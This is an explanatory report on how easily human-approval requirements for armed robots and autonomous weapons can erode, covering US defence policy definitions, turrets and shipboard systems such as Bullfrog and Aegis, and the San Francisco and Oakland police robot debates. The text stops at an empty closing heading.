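# How durable are human authorization requirements for armed robots and autonomous weapons?

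## What does it mean for a weapon to need a human's approval?

The American company Allen Control Systems makes the Bullfrog, a machine-gun turret. Mathews (2025) reported in *Fortune* that its software identifies enemy drones by computer vision and aims at them. A person then fires the gun.

The Bullfrog turret doesn't mechanically need a person to approve its shots. The barrel already points at the target, and Army Recognition's *US turns to AI-powered Bullfrog turret* lists a fully autonomous mode alongside the semi-autonomous one. An authorization requirement is what prevents the gun from firing without approval. The term covers any rule or mechanism that determines who must approve a use of force, and when. Such a requirement may rest on a software setting, a military policy, a contract, a statute or a physical lock. Armed forces have reasons to remove it, because radio links to operators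 fail and attacks can come faster than a person can respond. How long it lasts under that pressure depends partly on exactly what it requires, which the usual terms leave vague.

### The loop, and the Pentagon's definitions

A weapon that needs a person's approval to fire is usually said to have a "human in the loop". DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces the phrase to a 1965 NASA review of artificial intelligence, which sorted control systems by whether they had a person inside the control loop. In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch used these terms to define three kinds of weapon. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires with no human input. If the person does nothing, a weapon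 with a human on the loop still fires, but one with a human in the loop does not.

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a US Department of Defense directive first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which let a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revision changed "human operator" to "operator", but this seems to make little difference, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

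The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a primer for members of Congress, equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human "in the loop," operator-supervised autonomous weapons with a human "on the loop," and fully autonomous weapons with a human "out of the loop." American usage therefore counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous.

The directive calls a platform "remotely operated" when an operator actively controls it from somewhere else. The label describes only who is driving, so a remotely operated vehicle could in principle carry a gun that picks its own targets. In the sense that matters for police use, a remotely operated robot is one whose movement and use of force are both directed by a distant person.

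Under these definitions, an autonomous weapon is one that *can* select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that people *intend* to use only on targets an operator has chosen. A gun that can act alone might therefore count as semi-autonomous as long as nobody plans to use it that way. The directive closes part of this gap by treating weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous for the purpose of determining which weapons need senior officials' approval. Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review. Gubrud (2015) objected to the same exemption in the 2012 version, arguing that it allowed weapons meant to kill people as long as they were classed as semi-autonomous.

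The definition of autonomy is also very broad. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that it covers mundane systems that have existed for decades as well as futuristic ones.

The directive contains no general rule that a human must be in the loop, although Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite one. It requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. It adds that human judgment here does not mean manual control. According to an essay in the magazine Providence, the only firm commitment to a human in the loop is for nuclear weapons, in the 2022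 Nuclear Posture Review.

So where an American gunner must approve each shot, the requirement usually comes from a lower-level rule than the directive. For example, DiNapoli recounts that in 2021 the Pentagon said its rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may fire, still required a human in the loop for defence against small drones. Commanders can change rules of engagement without changing the directive.

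A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive, according to a letter of concern to the defense secretary from Gallego (2026), a US senator. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so this section uses the 2023 definitions.

### Where approval can sit

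An engagement, meaning one attack on one target, has roughly six steps. The right-hand column shows which steps a weapon may perform by itself and still count as semi-autonomous under the directive.

| Step | What happens | May a semi-autonomous weapon do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor picks something up | Yes |
| Identify | Software or a person works out what it is | Yes |
| Track | The sensor and the gun follow it | Yes |
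| Decide | Someone selects this target for attack | No |
| Fire | The weapon shoots, and a guided munition steers itself in | Yes, including the choice of moment, once an operator has selected the target |
| Assess | Someone checks the result and considers another shot | The definition does not mention it |

The machine may do nearly everything, leaving the person a single choice, which can come at different moments. In the Bullfrog's semi-autonomous mode, the person makes it after the gun has tracked a target and before it fires, and can see what the gun is pointing at. With a radar-guided missile, the choice comes earlier relative to the hit. As Providence describes the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991, the pilot finds a hostile aircraft on radar and releases the missile, which flies to the area, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft again and works out the intercept.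 A human is in the loop if the loop includes the release, but not if it covers only the missile's choice of course.

Approval can come earlier still, before the weapon has detected anything. A commander activates it for a certain area, period and type of target, and it then selects and attacks targets on its own. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, treat this as the core difficulty with autonomous weapons: the surroundings trigger the weapon, so the user does not know which target it will strike, or when or where. The directive draws a similar line. It counts a particular formation of tanks as a target group that an operator can select, but not a model of tank. A person who approves "any tank of this model in that valley" has therefore activated an autonomous weapon without approving any particular engagement.

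Finally, the person may hold only a veto, which is called being "on the loop." How useful the veto is depends on how many seconds pass between the machine's decision and the shot.

DiNapoli argues for dropping the loop vocabulary because it is ambiguous. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but on the loop if it means only keeping a distance from the car ahead. Sources also label the Bullfrog differently, and Janes, the defence reference publisher, calls it fully autonomous with a human on the loop. The objection is fair, but it can be met simply by defining the loop as one engagement. A human is then in the loop when the weapon cannot fire until a person approves that particular engagement.

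### Who, when, and whether the machine can act anyway

Even with the loop fixed, "human in the loop" runs together three questions that have separate answers.

The person who may approve a weapon's use could be the gunner, a platoon leader, a general or, for nuclear weapons, the president alone. Rules can also limit when and against what that person may approve its use. Most of the limits that Boulanin and colleagues list are of this kind, restricting the type of target, the area and duration of use, and whether civilians may be present. Whether the machine can physically fire without approval depends on its engineering, not on any order or policy, so a gun may have strict rules about who approves and when, and still be able to shoot without anyone's approval.

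Legislation can blur the difference between approval and oversight. Three members of the US House introduced a bill in July 2026 that would subject lethal uses of autonomous or AI-enabled weapons to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). On an ordinary reading of "or", oversight would be enough, so a weapon that fires by itself while somebody watches could comply.

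### How a requirement fails

The most direct way to end an approval requirement is for someone with access to change the weapon's mode setting, a software parameter that determines which actions it may take without fresh human input. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, has many features to prevent accidental firing, but StrategyPage (2020) reports that customers can have most of them modified so that software both detects and shoots. It is unclear whether the gun has ever hit anyone in that mode.

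Events can also make an approval requirement unworkable even if nobody has changed it. The link to the operator may drop, or ten drones may arrive in the time it takes to approve fire on two. The weapon then either holds its fire, and is perhaps lost, or shoots without approval, and its designers have to choose between these outcomes in advance. People also cite such situations when they argue for a new rule. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led the US-Canadian air defence command, told senators that the military had to move away from the human in the loop and towards the human on the loop, to decide "at the speed of relevance" (DiNapoli quotes the exchange at length).

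Operators can also keep approving strikes after they have stopped exercising judgment. They press the button each time but no longer have enough time or information to disagree, or are no longer inclined to, which psychologists call automation bias. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised the concern about time at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. The loss of judgment is hard to detect from records because the log shows a human approval for every strike.

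Finally, a requirement can stay in force, and people can obey it, while the range of what they may approve grows. This is function creep, the spread of a tool from the rare cases that justified it to ordinary ones. For instance, the directive exempts certain supervised autonomous weapons from senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attack and target only materiel (equipment, not people). If officials extended that exemption to weapons that target people, a human would still supervise every engagement. The requirement for human approval could also stay in force if the authority to approve moved from a colonel to a sergeant.

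### What "durable" means

A requirement is durable if it is hard to remove. Rough measures of this are how many people must agree to remove it, how long removal takes, and whether outsiders would notice.

On a weapon whose gunner can change modes at the control panel, one person can remove the need for approval in a few seconds, and probably nobody else would find out. The Defense Department's directive is harder to change. Rewriting it takes time and involves several offices, and the defense secretary must tell the defense committees of Congress about any change within 30 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes. A statute is harder still to change, since repeal ordinarily takes votes in both chambers and happens in public.

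Notice is the weakest of the three for American weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions to the Pentagon about how it was carrying out the reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of March 2026 senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Congress now gets an annual report on the subject, so some legislators could notice a change even if the public does not.

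Counting the people who must agree to remove an approval requirement suits some failures better than others. A jammed link can cause the requirement to be bypassed, or haste can reduce it to a formality, without anyone deciding to remove it. In those cases the count is zero, and the only protection left is someone noticing afterwards or a weapon that cannot fire without approval.

An approval requirement can also be durable without producing good decisions. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position. He authorized them to engage, and two Rangers were wounded. He was the right person to approve the attack and had better information than most ground commanders get, but his decision was wrong. Ramos still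 wants people to make such decisions in close ground combat, with machines informing them. He bases this view on the quality of human judgment, which is a separate issue from how easily an army could stop requiring human approval.

### What police evidence can and cannot show

Some of the best records of how rules about force change come from American police departments, which have debated armed robots in public and have used Tasers, a less-lethal weapon, for decades. The directive covers only the Defense Department, so it does not bind them. More importantly, an officer steers the robot and triggers whatever it carries by remote control, and an officer fires a Taser by hand.

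Police evidence therefore bears on who may approve force and in what circumstances. It can show whether departments keep using a tool only in the rare emergencies that justified it, whether permission spreads from specialists to ordinary patrol officers, and how many people had to agree to the change. It cannot show whether a machine will act without approval, because police robots are unable to. A police robot that loses its radio link does not shoot, but a drone that can select its own targets may still do so, depending on how its software is configured.

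## When is autonomy really one setting away?

Whether changing a setting would let an armed machine attack on its own depends on how much of the work its computer already does and where the system checks for human approval. A police bomb-disposal robot lacks almost everything it would need to do this, whereas an Aegis warship, whose radar and computers run its air defences, has had it all for decades.

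### From a track to a shot

A fire-control system is the set of sensors, computers and motors that points a weapon at a moving target. Defense Tech Signals' *Allen Control Systems*, a newsletter profile of the Bullfrog's maker, describes how the turret does this. An array of cameras watches the sky without emitting any signal that would give the gun away. Neural networks trained on millions of labelled images pick out drones. The software follows a drone from frame to frame to build a track, a running estimate of its position and motion. It then predicts where the drone will be when a bullet reaches it and aims the gun accordingly, allowing for wind and gravity.

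A computer can aim at a moving drone better than a soldier can. Suppose, as a rough example, that a drone is 200 metres away and crossing at 20 metres per second, and that the bullet averages 800 metres per second. The drone moves 5 metres in the quarter of a second the bullet takes to arrive, so the gun has to aim that far ahead of it. The gun also has to aim about 30 centimetres high, because the bullet falls that far on the way. A soldier with a rifle estimates both distances by eye. The company claims that the Bullfrog points to within a sixtieth of a degree, which is about 6 centimetres at that range.

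Once the gun is aimed correctly, it needs only a trigger signal to fire. Designers can put the approval check in the firing circuit, at the operator's console or in the software's rules.

A check in the firing circuit prevents software from firing the weapon by itself. For example, a 2011 briefing to NDIA, an American defence industry association, described a controller for a 20 mm aircraft gun with no microcontroller and no embedded software. Its only connections to the rest of the aircraft were power, safety interlocks and the triggers. Because the controller ran no program, somebody would have to rewire the gun, not just change a setting, to make it fire by itself.

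When the authorization check is at the console, the operator presses a button and the computer then works the trigger. The computer is able to fire at any time and waits for the button only because it was programmed to. Its programmers must also decide what it does if nobody presses anything. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes a hypothetical drone that requests permission to strike a vehicle heading for a residential area. The operator is still thinking when the best moment to strike is about to pass. The drone's programmers chose to treat silence as consent, so it fires and kills six noncombatants.

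The check can also be a rule the computer follows to determine which targets need a person's approval. Warship crews have long worked with such rules.

### The Bullfrog

The Bullfrog's human authorization check seems to happen at the console. Mathews describes a person pressing a button for the system to shoot, which suggests that the turret's own electronics operate the trigger. The company's statements suggest the same. According to Tangermann's *US Military Tests AI-Powered Machine Gun*, chief strategy officer Brice Cooper told Wired in 2024 that the turret was "fully autonomous-capable" and that the company was "just waiting for the government to determine its needs". If Cooper was right, the turret needed no new sensors or machinery to fire by itself.

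Tangermann attributes the continuing need for approval to strict policies on lethal autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon's directive does not require approval, so the rule probably comes from the customer's own orders or specifications.

By March 2025 the company was stressing human control. It told Mathews that a United Nations resolution calling for talks on autonomous weapons would not affect it, because it automated only the aiming and humans kept full control. This is compatible with Cooper's claim, which was about what the gun can do rather than how people use it. The two statements also suit different audiences. Defense One's *SOCOM to get robotic anti-drone turret for maritime platforms* (2025) reported that in September, after the company won a contract with US Special Operations Command, its president, Steve Simoni, argued that all American weapons needed "some form of additional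 autonomy". At least some buyers want more autonomy too. The same article quotes Vincent Grizio, who manages vehicle programmes for special operations forces, on the goal of a counter-drone vehicle that "we can just send" somewhere to do its mission.

The Marine Corps then chose the Bullfrog for its Light Marine Air Defense Integrated System (L-MADIS), which rides on two small all-terrain vehicles and relies mostly on electronic warfare. Sampson (2026), in *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*, reported the choice on 21 July 2026, adding that the Army and Navy already used the turret and that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force had approved it. TechSpot reports that the first contract, for a prototype, is worth $6.2 million. The gun is for drones that jamming cannot stop. Eric B, in *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense*,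 explains that these include autonomous drones that fly without a radio link. The Marines are therefore buying the turret partly because their opponents use drones that no longer depend on a human operator.

Accounts of the human role conflict. Sengupta's Janes article, *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, describes a human on the loop, whereas TechSpot describes an operator approving each shot. The Defense Post's *Allen Control to Integrate Bullfrog Weapon System on Key US Army Vehicles* describes the turret as working in "autonomous or semi-autonomous modes, with human authorization required to fire". If both modes require authorization, the difference between them is unclear. Perhaps "autonomous" here means only that the turret searches for targets by itself before a person authorizes fire. Allen Control Systems' press release on the Marine contract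 calls the Bullfrog an "autonomous weapon system" and does not mention operator approval.

Some of this is probably loose wording. But Sengupta was writing about sales to South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, whose forces the Pentagon's directive does not bind, while TechSpot was writing about the Marines. The simplest explanation is that the turret has both modes and customers choose between them, which would fit Cooper's statement and Army Recognition's list of modes. It is unclear who can switch modes. If the gunner can, the human authorization requirement is about as weak as it could be, but if only the company can, by shipping different software, removing the requirement takes a contract change and action by at least two organisations.

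### The turret with no wire to the trigger

The US Army argued publicly about the same question in 2019. Its acquisition chief, Bruce Jette, had ordered an experimental turret, with a targeting system called ATLAS, that would detect vehicles, judge whether they were hostile and aim a 50 mm cannon at them. Breaking Defense reported that ATLAS would have no physical connection to the trigger, so a person would have to fire the gun. No software update could remove this check, because it is in the firing circuit.

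Critics replied that the Army could easily modify the turret, and Jette's own remarks supported their case. At an Army association event that May, Jette said of the turret, "It just shoots. I flip it on." Field (2019), in *Top US Army official*, quotes this along with Jette's serious engineering argument. Jette argued that if engineers build detection, identification, aiming and firing as separate pieces with a person between them, the pieces fit together badly. Jette preferred to build the whole sequence to run without stopping and then add "breakpoints" where a person could step in. A system built this way already works without human approval, and removing the breakpoints restores the original design.

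Jette also described a looser form of control. The system would propose, say, five targets, a person would approve the list, and the gun would then engage those five and no others. An officer might clear a whole platoon of robots to fire in this way after looking at images from a drone. Jette called this having a human "on the loop". It is really closer to "in the loop", since someone has approved each target. (When Sengupta says that the Bullfrog has a human on the loop, this may be what is meant.)

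Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley and a prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that with group approval the algorithm would be making the recognition and firing decisions, and that it was then a short journey to fully autonomous tanks. He seems half right. An officer who looks properly at five images and approves all five has made five decisions, even if the software chose which images to show. But Jette's plan needed an automatic trigger, which, as Breaking Defense pointed out, ATLAS didn't have. To let an officer approve five targets at once, the Army would have to connect the computer to the gun, after offering the lack of that connection as reassurance. Only software would then stop the gun from firing on a sixth target. A fairly small change to when a person approves would therefore have removed the physical barrier to firing with no approval.

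### Warships with the setting built in

The Phalanx, in production for the US Navy since 1978, is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. According to GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an official fact sheet, it automatically searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires, judges whether it has destroyed the target and ceases fire. It has two main modes. In automatic mode the computer chooses the target and shoots, though an operator can break off the engagement. In manual mode the gun does nearly the same work. It finds the target, classifies it as a threat and recommends firing, but the operator must fire. The crew can switch from manual to automatic at a panel aboard ship, which moves the human from in the loop to on the loop.

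Aegis is the larger system that runs the air defences of American cruisers and destroyers. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as a complete weapon system "from detection to kill", with a radar that can follow more than 100 targets at once. Besides a switch, the crew has "doctrine statements", rules that operators write to tell the computer what to do with targets that meet certain conditions. A made-up example is to engage automatically anything that approaches the ship above a given speed and below a given height, with no friendly identification. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ships' manuals, refers to crews inserting doctrine to "adjust and select automated system reactions". The department also expects those manuals to cover manual, semiautomatic and automatic ways of assigning threats to weapons.

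An approval requirement written like this can disappear for some targets and stay for others. If an officer lowers the speed threshold in the made-up rule, the ship can shoot at a slower class of aircraft without anyone's approval, even though no one has switched it to "automatic". Breaking Defense notes that the automatic mode, which the Navy intended for waves of missiles too fast for people to handle, could also shoot down crewed aircraft.

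The Phalanx also provides some evidence that automation does not always replace manual control once it is available. The gun has had an automatic mode since the 1970s, but its designers still gave crews a manual one. Automation is unusually easy to justify at sea, though, because nearly everything that flies at a warship like a missile is a missile.

### What would have to change in each machine

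The table shows what each of four machines would need to choose and attack a target without a person approving the attack. The first two entries are based on how such machines generally work, and individual models differ.

| | Bomb-disposal robot carrying a charge | Commercial police drone | Counter-drone turret (Bullfrog) | Aegis ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Software to recognise a target; the cameras only serve the operator | Software to choose a target; many models can already follow one | Nothing new to find drones, but perhaps a way to tell friend from foe | Nothing new |
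| Hardware | A link from a computer to the detonator | A weapon and a way to fire or release it | Apparently nothing | Nothing |
| Software | Driving, choosing a target and detonating | Choosing a target and firing | Apparently nothing beyond the mode setting | Nothing beyond the crew's own rules |
| Testing and certification | All of it, from the start | All of it, from the start | Tests of the unattended mode, and perhaps a Pentagon review | Nothing for modes already in service |
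| Is one setting enough? | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Who can make the change? | An engineering team | The manufacturer, or engineers who modify the drone | The company or the military customer, and possibly the gunner | The crew |

The police robots are not one setting away from autonomy. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive charge on a bomb-disposal robot. A city council could authorize such use repeatedly without bringing the robot any closer to choosing a target.

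The Pentagon review listed in the turret's column might not happen. A Bullfrog on a Marine vehicle, shooting at drones under human supervision, could plausibly qualify for the directive's exemption for supervised defensive weapons, though not if it were shooting at people. TechSpot noticed that the company's footage shows the turret switching from targets in the air to targets on the ground, with no visible software protection against identifying people as targets. A video cannot show what the code forbids, but this one suggests that the limit to drones is also set in software.

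A machine can also move from one category to another. Defense Tech Signals reports that Allen Control Systems can license its fire-control software separately for other makers' remote weapon stations. Armies have many of these mounts, and soldiers usually aim them through a screen. With the software, a mount could find and track targets, and a person's approval would become one of its settings. Building a new armed robot from existing parts can be quick. In 2026, at Fort Carson in Colorado, Allen Control Systems and five other companies took under 48 hours to put a Bullfrog on a robotic vehicle with a radar and another firm's autonomy software. Defense Tech Signals calls the result an autonomous hunter-killer, though it is unclear whether the robot ever fired without approval.

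### Is a mode the same as a capability?

A weapon can have a setting for autonomous operation long before that mode is fit to use. There are good reasons to doubt that the Bullfrog could do its job unattended, even if its menu offers that option.

Some obstacles to autonomy are mechanical. Jeans, a Reuters reporter, described a 2025 demonstration of a gun turret near Austin for the Army, intelligence officials and investors. The turret shot a drone down in flames, but later the gun jammed, and drones flew towards it and away again unharmed. Simoni said the product was in its "post-adolescent stage". A jam would also stop a gun with a human in the loop, but a crew can clear it, whereas an unattended turret stays jammed.

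The drones' acceleration also makes them hard to hit. Simoni told Wired, as quoted by Tangermann, that the target may be accelerating at five times the force of gravity a couple of hundred yards away. A bullet takes a quarter of a second to cover 200 metres, and in that time such a drone could end up about 1.5 metres from where the software expected it. That is about 25 times the pointing error the company claims, so very accurate motors do not guarantee hits.

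The reported test results are also limited. At an Army exercise called Project Convergence, the Bullfrog killed all seven drones that came within range in one scenario, according to Defense Tech Signals. This is a good result, but a turret that kills only 65 percent of its targets would kill seven out of seven about one time in twenty, if each engagement is independent. More importantly, we can't tell from a count of kills what else the gun would have shot at. The company claims that its software has a false-negative rate under 2 percent, so it misses fewer than one drone in fifty. For unattended fire, the false-positive rate matters more, which is how often the software mistakes a bird or a friendly aircraft for an enemy drone. Mike Clementi, a former congressional defence appropriator, raised the problem of telling friend from foe in the same Wired article. Allen Control Systems is working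 on an optical system that would let friendly unmanned vehicles identify themselves without radio. Where friendly machines don't carry something like it, the person at the console has to identify them, and no one would do this if the gun fired unattended.

Even the turret's status in the field is uncertain. The company says that the Army and Navy have deployed it. Roaten's *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* reports that three of the four variants had not reached troops as of December 2025. The company's chief executive, Michael Wior, told Janes that month that the Army would begin with a feasibility study on combat vehicles and hold a large live test in October 2026. Roaten's *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon* says it was unclear after the Marine Corps announcement which variant the Marines would get, although TechSpot names the M240 machine-gun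 version. "Deployed" may mean little more than that some units are trying the turret out. "Fully autonomous-capable" is also a sales claim, and the company's president boasted to Jeans of being a brilliant marketer.

Jette promised that engineers would search every piece of the ATLAS code for unexpected behaviour before any live firing, and would add the human controls before connecting the system to even an unloaded gun. These precautions are sensible, but live-fire tests run with the controls in place would not have shown how the turret behaved without them.

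Aegis also had gaps in its testing after decades at sea. In 2018, DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, found that the Navy had cancelled cyber-survivability testing for one version of the system and might deploy another without any. The office also said it needed an accredited simulation before it could properly assess how well the newest destroyers would defend themselves against a raid of several missiles, the kind of attack that justifies the automatic mode. The Navy may have fixed these problems since, but the findings show that a mode can be in service for years while its testers still lack the tools to assess part of what it does.

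The sceptical case is therefore strong as a description of the Bullfrog so far, but it gives less reason to expect the approval requirement to last. An unreliable mode is unattractive to a commander who has a better option, such as a gunner with a working link and enough time. If the link is dead and six drones are coming in, the commander may have no other defence, and a turret that hits 65 percent of its targets becomes attractive. Ukraine has already tested fully autonomous drones under that sort of pressure. Russell made a political version of the point in 2019, predicting that militaries would drop requirements for human control "as soon as it's politically convenient to do so", which does not depend on the machines being reliable.

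Unreliability is also a temporary obstacle. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, welcomed ATLAS because testing would show how often the algorithms erred and whether people could trust them. He argued that officials could have an informed debate about which tasks to hand over only after such testing. That is reasonable, and it means that using the weapon with a human in the loop helps build the case for removing the human. Each time a gunner approves or refuses a shot, the system can record what the software proposed and what the gunner decided. If the two agree 99 times in 100, an officer who wants faster shooting can cite that rate. The rate will overstate the software's reliability to the extent that gunners approve whatever appears on the screen.

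## What happened when American police sought to arm robots?

Arguments over arming American police robots have been about who may order them to use force, and when. Dallas police first faced this question during an emergency, and Oakland and San Francisco discussed it in public meetings six years later.

### Dallas, July 2016

In July 2016 a sniper in Dallas killed five police officers and injured nine other people. After a gun battle, police negotiated with him for about two hours, according to *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Halts Lethal Robot Policy* (Grimes, 2022). When the talks failed, officers strapped plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered the robot close to him and detonated the explosive, killing him. No American police force had killed a suspect with a robot before, according to *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022).

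The police chief, David Brown, said afterwards that he had approved the plan. The department does not seem to have had any policy on using robots this way. The general law on deadly force applied, and it depends on whether someone poses an imminent threat to life and hardly at all on which tool the police use. One person could therefore authorize the killing during the standoff, using a weapon that his officers had just improvised.

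Dallas's lethal use of a robot did not start a trend. *Regulating Police Robots*, a survey by the legal scholars Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, recounts that sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used a robot the same year to take a gun away from a barricaded man. When San Francisco debated its own rule in late 2022, the ACLU of San Diego, a civil liberties group, still described Dallas as the country's only lethal use of a police robot. Few departments had a rule against such use in those six years, but sieges like the one in Dallas are rare, so even an eager department might not have had a reason to use a robot this way.

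### What California's AB 481 requires

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 481 on 30 September 2021. It applies to what it calls military equipment, a category that includes armoured vehicles, flashbang grenades, some rifles and any remotely piloted vehicle, in the air or on the ground, whether or not it carries a weapon. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) sets out the law's main duties:

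- A police department must publish an inventory and a use policy. The policy has to give the purpose, authorized uses, cost, rules and training for each type of equipment, and say who oversees it.
- The local governing body must approve the policy by a vote. It may do so only if it finds, among other things, that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe.
- The department needs approval again before it uses equipment "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved".
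- Each year the department must report how it used the equipment and hold a public meeting, and the governing body must decide whether to renew its approval.

The third duty is meant to prevent function creep. A department permitted to use a robot to inspect a suspicious package would need a new public vote before sending it after a suspect or letting a different group of people operate it.

What the law covers, though, depends heavily on how police classify their equipment. Mission Local (2022), a San Francisco news site, reported that the city's police left all 608 of their semi-automatic assault rifles out of the first draft of their inventory. They added the rifles when a supervisor objected, then removed 375 because the chief defined those as standard-issue service weapons, which the law exempts. Civil liberties lawyers disputed that reading. Police may also replace existing equipment,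 up to a value of $10 million, without a new vote.

AB 481 does not itself settle whether robots may use force. Jennifer Tu, who was tracking the new policies for the American Friends Service Committee, told Mission Local that most departments had apparently not mentioned robots, leaving only general restrictions in place. Har and Lauer found just two cities in California whose police had publicly discussed armed robots as part of the process.

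### Oakland, October 2022

Oakland's debate was about a bomb-squad tool called a PAN disruptor, which attaches to a robot and uses a blank shotgun shell to blast a bomb apart with pressurized water. Mission Local reported that Oakland police, in discussions with the department's civilian oversight council, acknowledged that they could load the disruptor with live rounds in an emergency. Changing the cartridge would have turned the tool into a gun without any change to the robot, mount or operator.

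Oakland police dropped the idea in October 2022, less than a week after the public objected, according to EFF (2022) (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group). Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), an Associated Press story, adds that they settled for arming robots with pepper spray instead of shotguns. The police also told Mission Local that they hoped to pursue the lethal option in future. The objectors had persuaded them to withdraw the lethal proposal, but the police could bring it back.

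### San Francisco's two votes

San Francisco police had 17 robots in 2022, 12 of them working. All were remotely operated, and officers had never used one to attack anyone. One robot was the same model Dallas police had used. The department's first draft policy did not mention lethal force by robots, and city rules had never allowed or forbidden it. The policy's wording then changed four times.

| Stage | Rule on robots and force | Who could approve deadly force |
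|---|---|---|
| First police draft | None | No rank named |
| Change by Supervisor Aaron Peskin in committee | No force against any person | Nobody |
| Police rewrite, which the committee recommended on 14 November | Deadly force if loss of life is imminent and the risk outweighs other options | No rank named |
| Board of Supervisors, 29 November | Deadly force once officers have tried the alternatives, or have concluded that they would fail | The chief or either of two deputies |
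| Board of Supervisors, 6 December | No deadly force | Nobody |

Peskin chaired the Rules Committee, which examined the draft before the full board did. A week after he wrote in his ban on armed robots, the police crossed it out and replaced it with the first written permission for them that the city had drafted. The new sentence said robots "will only be used as a deadly force option" when a risk to the lives of the public or officers was imminent and would "outweigh any other force option available to SFPD". A risk can't outweigh an option, so the police presumably meant that a robot had to be better than every alternative. Peskin told Mission Local that he accepted the sentence because the department had persuaded him that lethal force might sometimes be the only option.

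On 29 November the board rewrote the test and specified that only the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could approve a lethal use. (A CNN report carried by NBC Palm Springs (2022) mentions two such officials, but the ordinance lists three.) The amendment was less strict about when they could approve one. Officers did not have to try alternatives first, as long as they had considered them and decided that they would not work. The board passed the amended ordinance 8–3, with Supervisors Dean Preston, Hillary Ronen and Shamann Walton opposed.

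The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), issued the same day, ruled out fitting robots with firearms. It said that in extreme circumstances a robot might carry an explosive charge to breach a building with a violent or armed person inside, and that the blast would "incapacitate or disorient" that person. It also said that the policy let the department go on using its tools as it always had, which is hard to reconcile with the next sentence, where it said that the department had never before addressed the use of force by robot.

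The 29 November vote was only a first reading. San Francisco ordinances need a second vote, so the permission never took effect, and opponents had a week to oppose it before that vote. The following Monday, protesters gathered at City Hall. The Associated Press counted dozens, while a statement from Preston's side, *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*, put the number at over 100. The statement also mentions doubts about whether the first vote had met the state law's transparency requirements. Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) reported that Supervisor Gordon Mar, who had voted for the permission, had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent it would set for other cities.

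News reports of the 6 December meeting give different vote counts, and the Associated Press described a unanimous vote for the ban. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022) show that there were several votes. Peskin first moved to delete the wording added on 29 November, and this carried 6–5. Read literally, the deletion would have restored the police version, which allowed deadly force without limiting which ranks could authorize it. That may be why Ronen and Walton, who both opposed armed robots, voted against it. The board unanimously cancelled that vote. Peskin then moved the same deletion with a new sentence, "robots will not be used as a deadly force option". This passed 8–3, with Matt Dorsey, Rafael Mandelman and Catherine Stefani opposed, and the whole ordinance then passed 11–0. The final vote, on 13 December, was 10–1, with only Dorsey against.

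Five of the eleven supervisors (Connie Chan, Mar, Myrna Melgar, Peskin and Ahsha Safai) voted for the permission and, a week later, for the ban. The board had taken no position before the first vote. The robots and the trained officers who operated them stayed the same throughout.

The required second vote was an institutional lock, a procedure that made the rule harder to change. The week between votes helped the opponents of armed robots this time, but it would also give police time to lobby against a ban.

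### Does the ban still stand?

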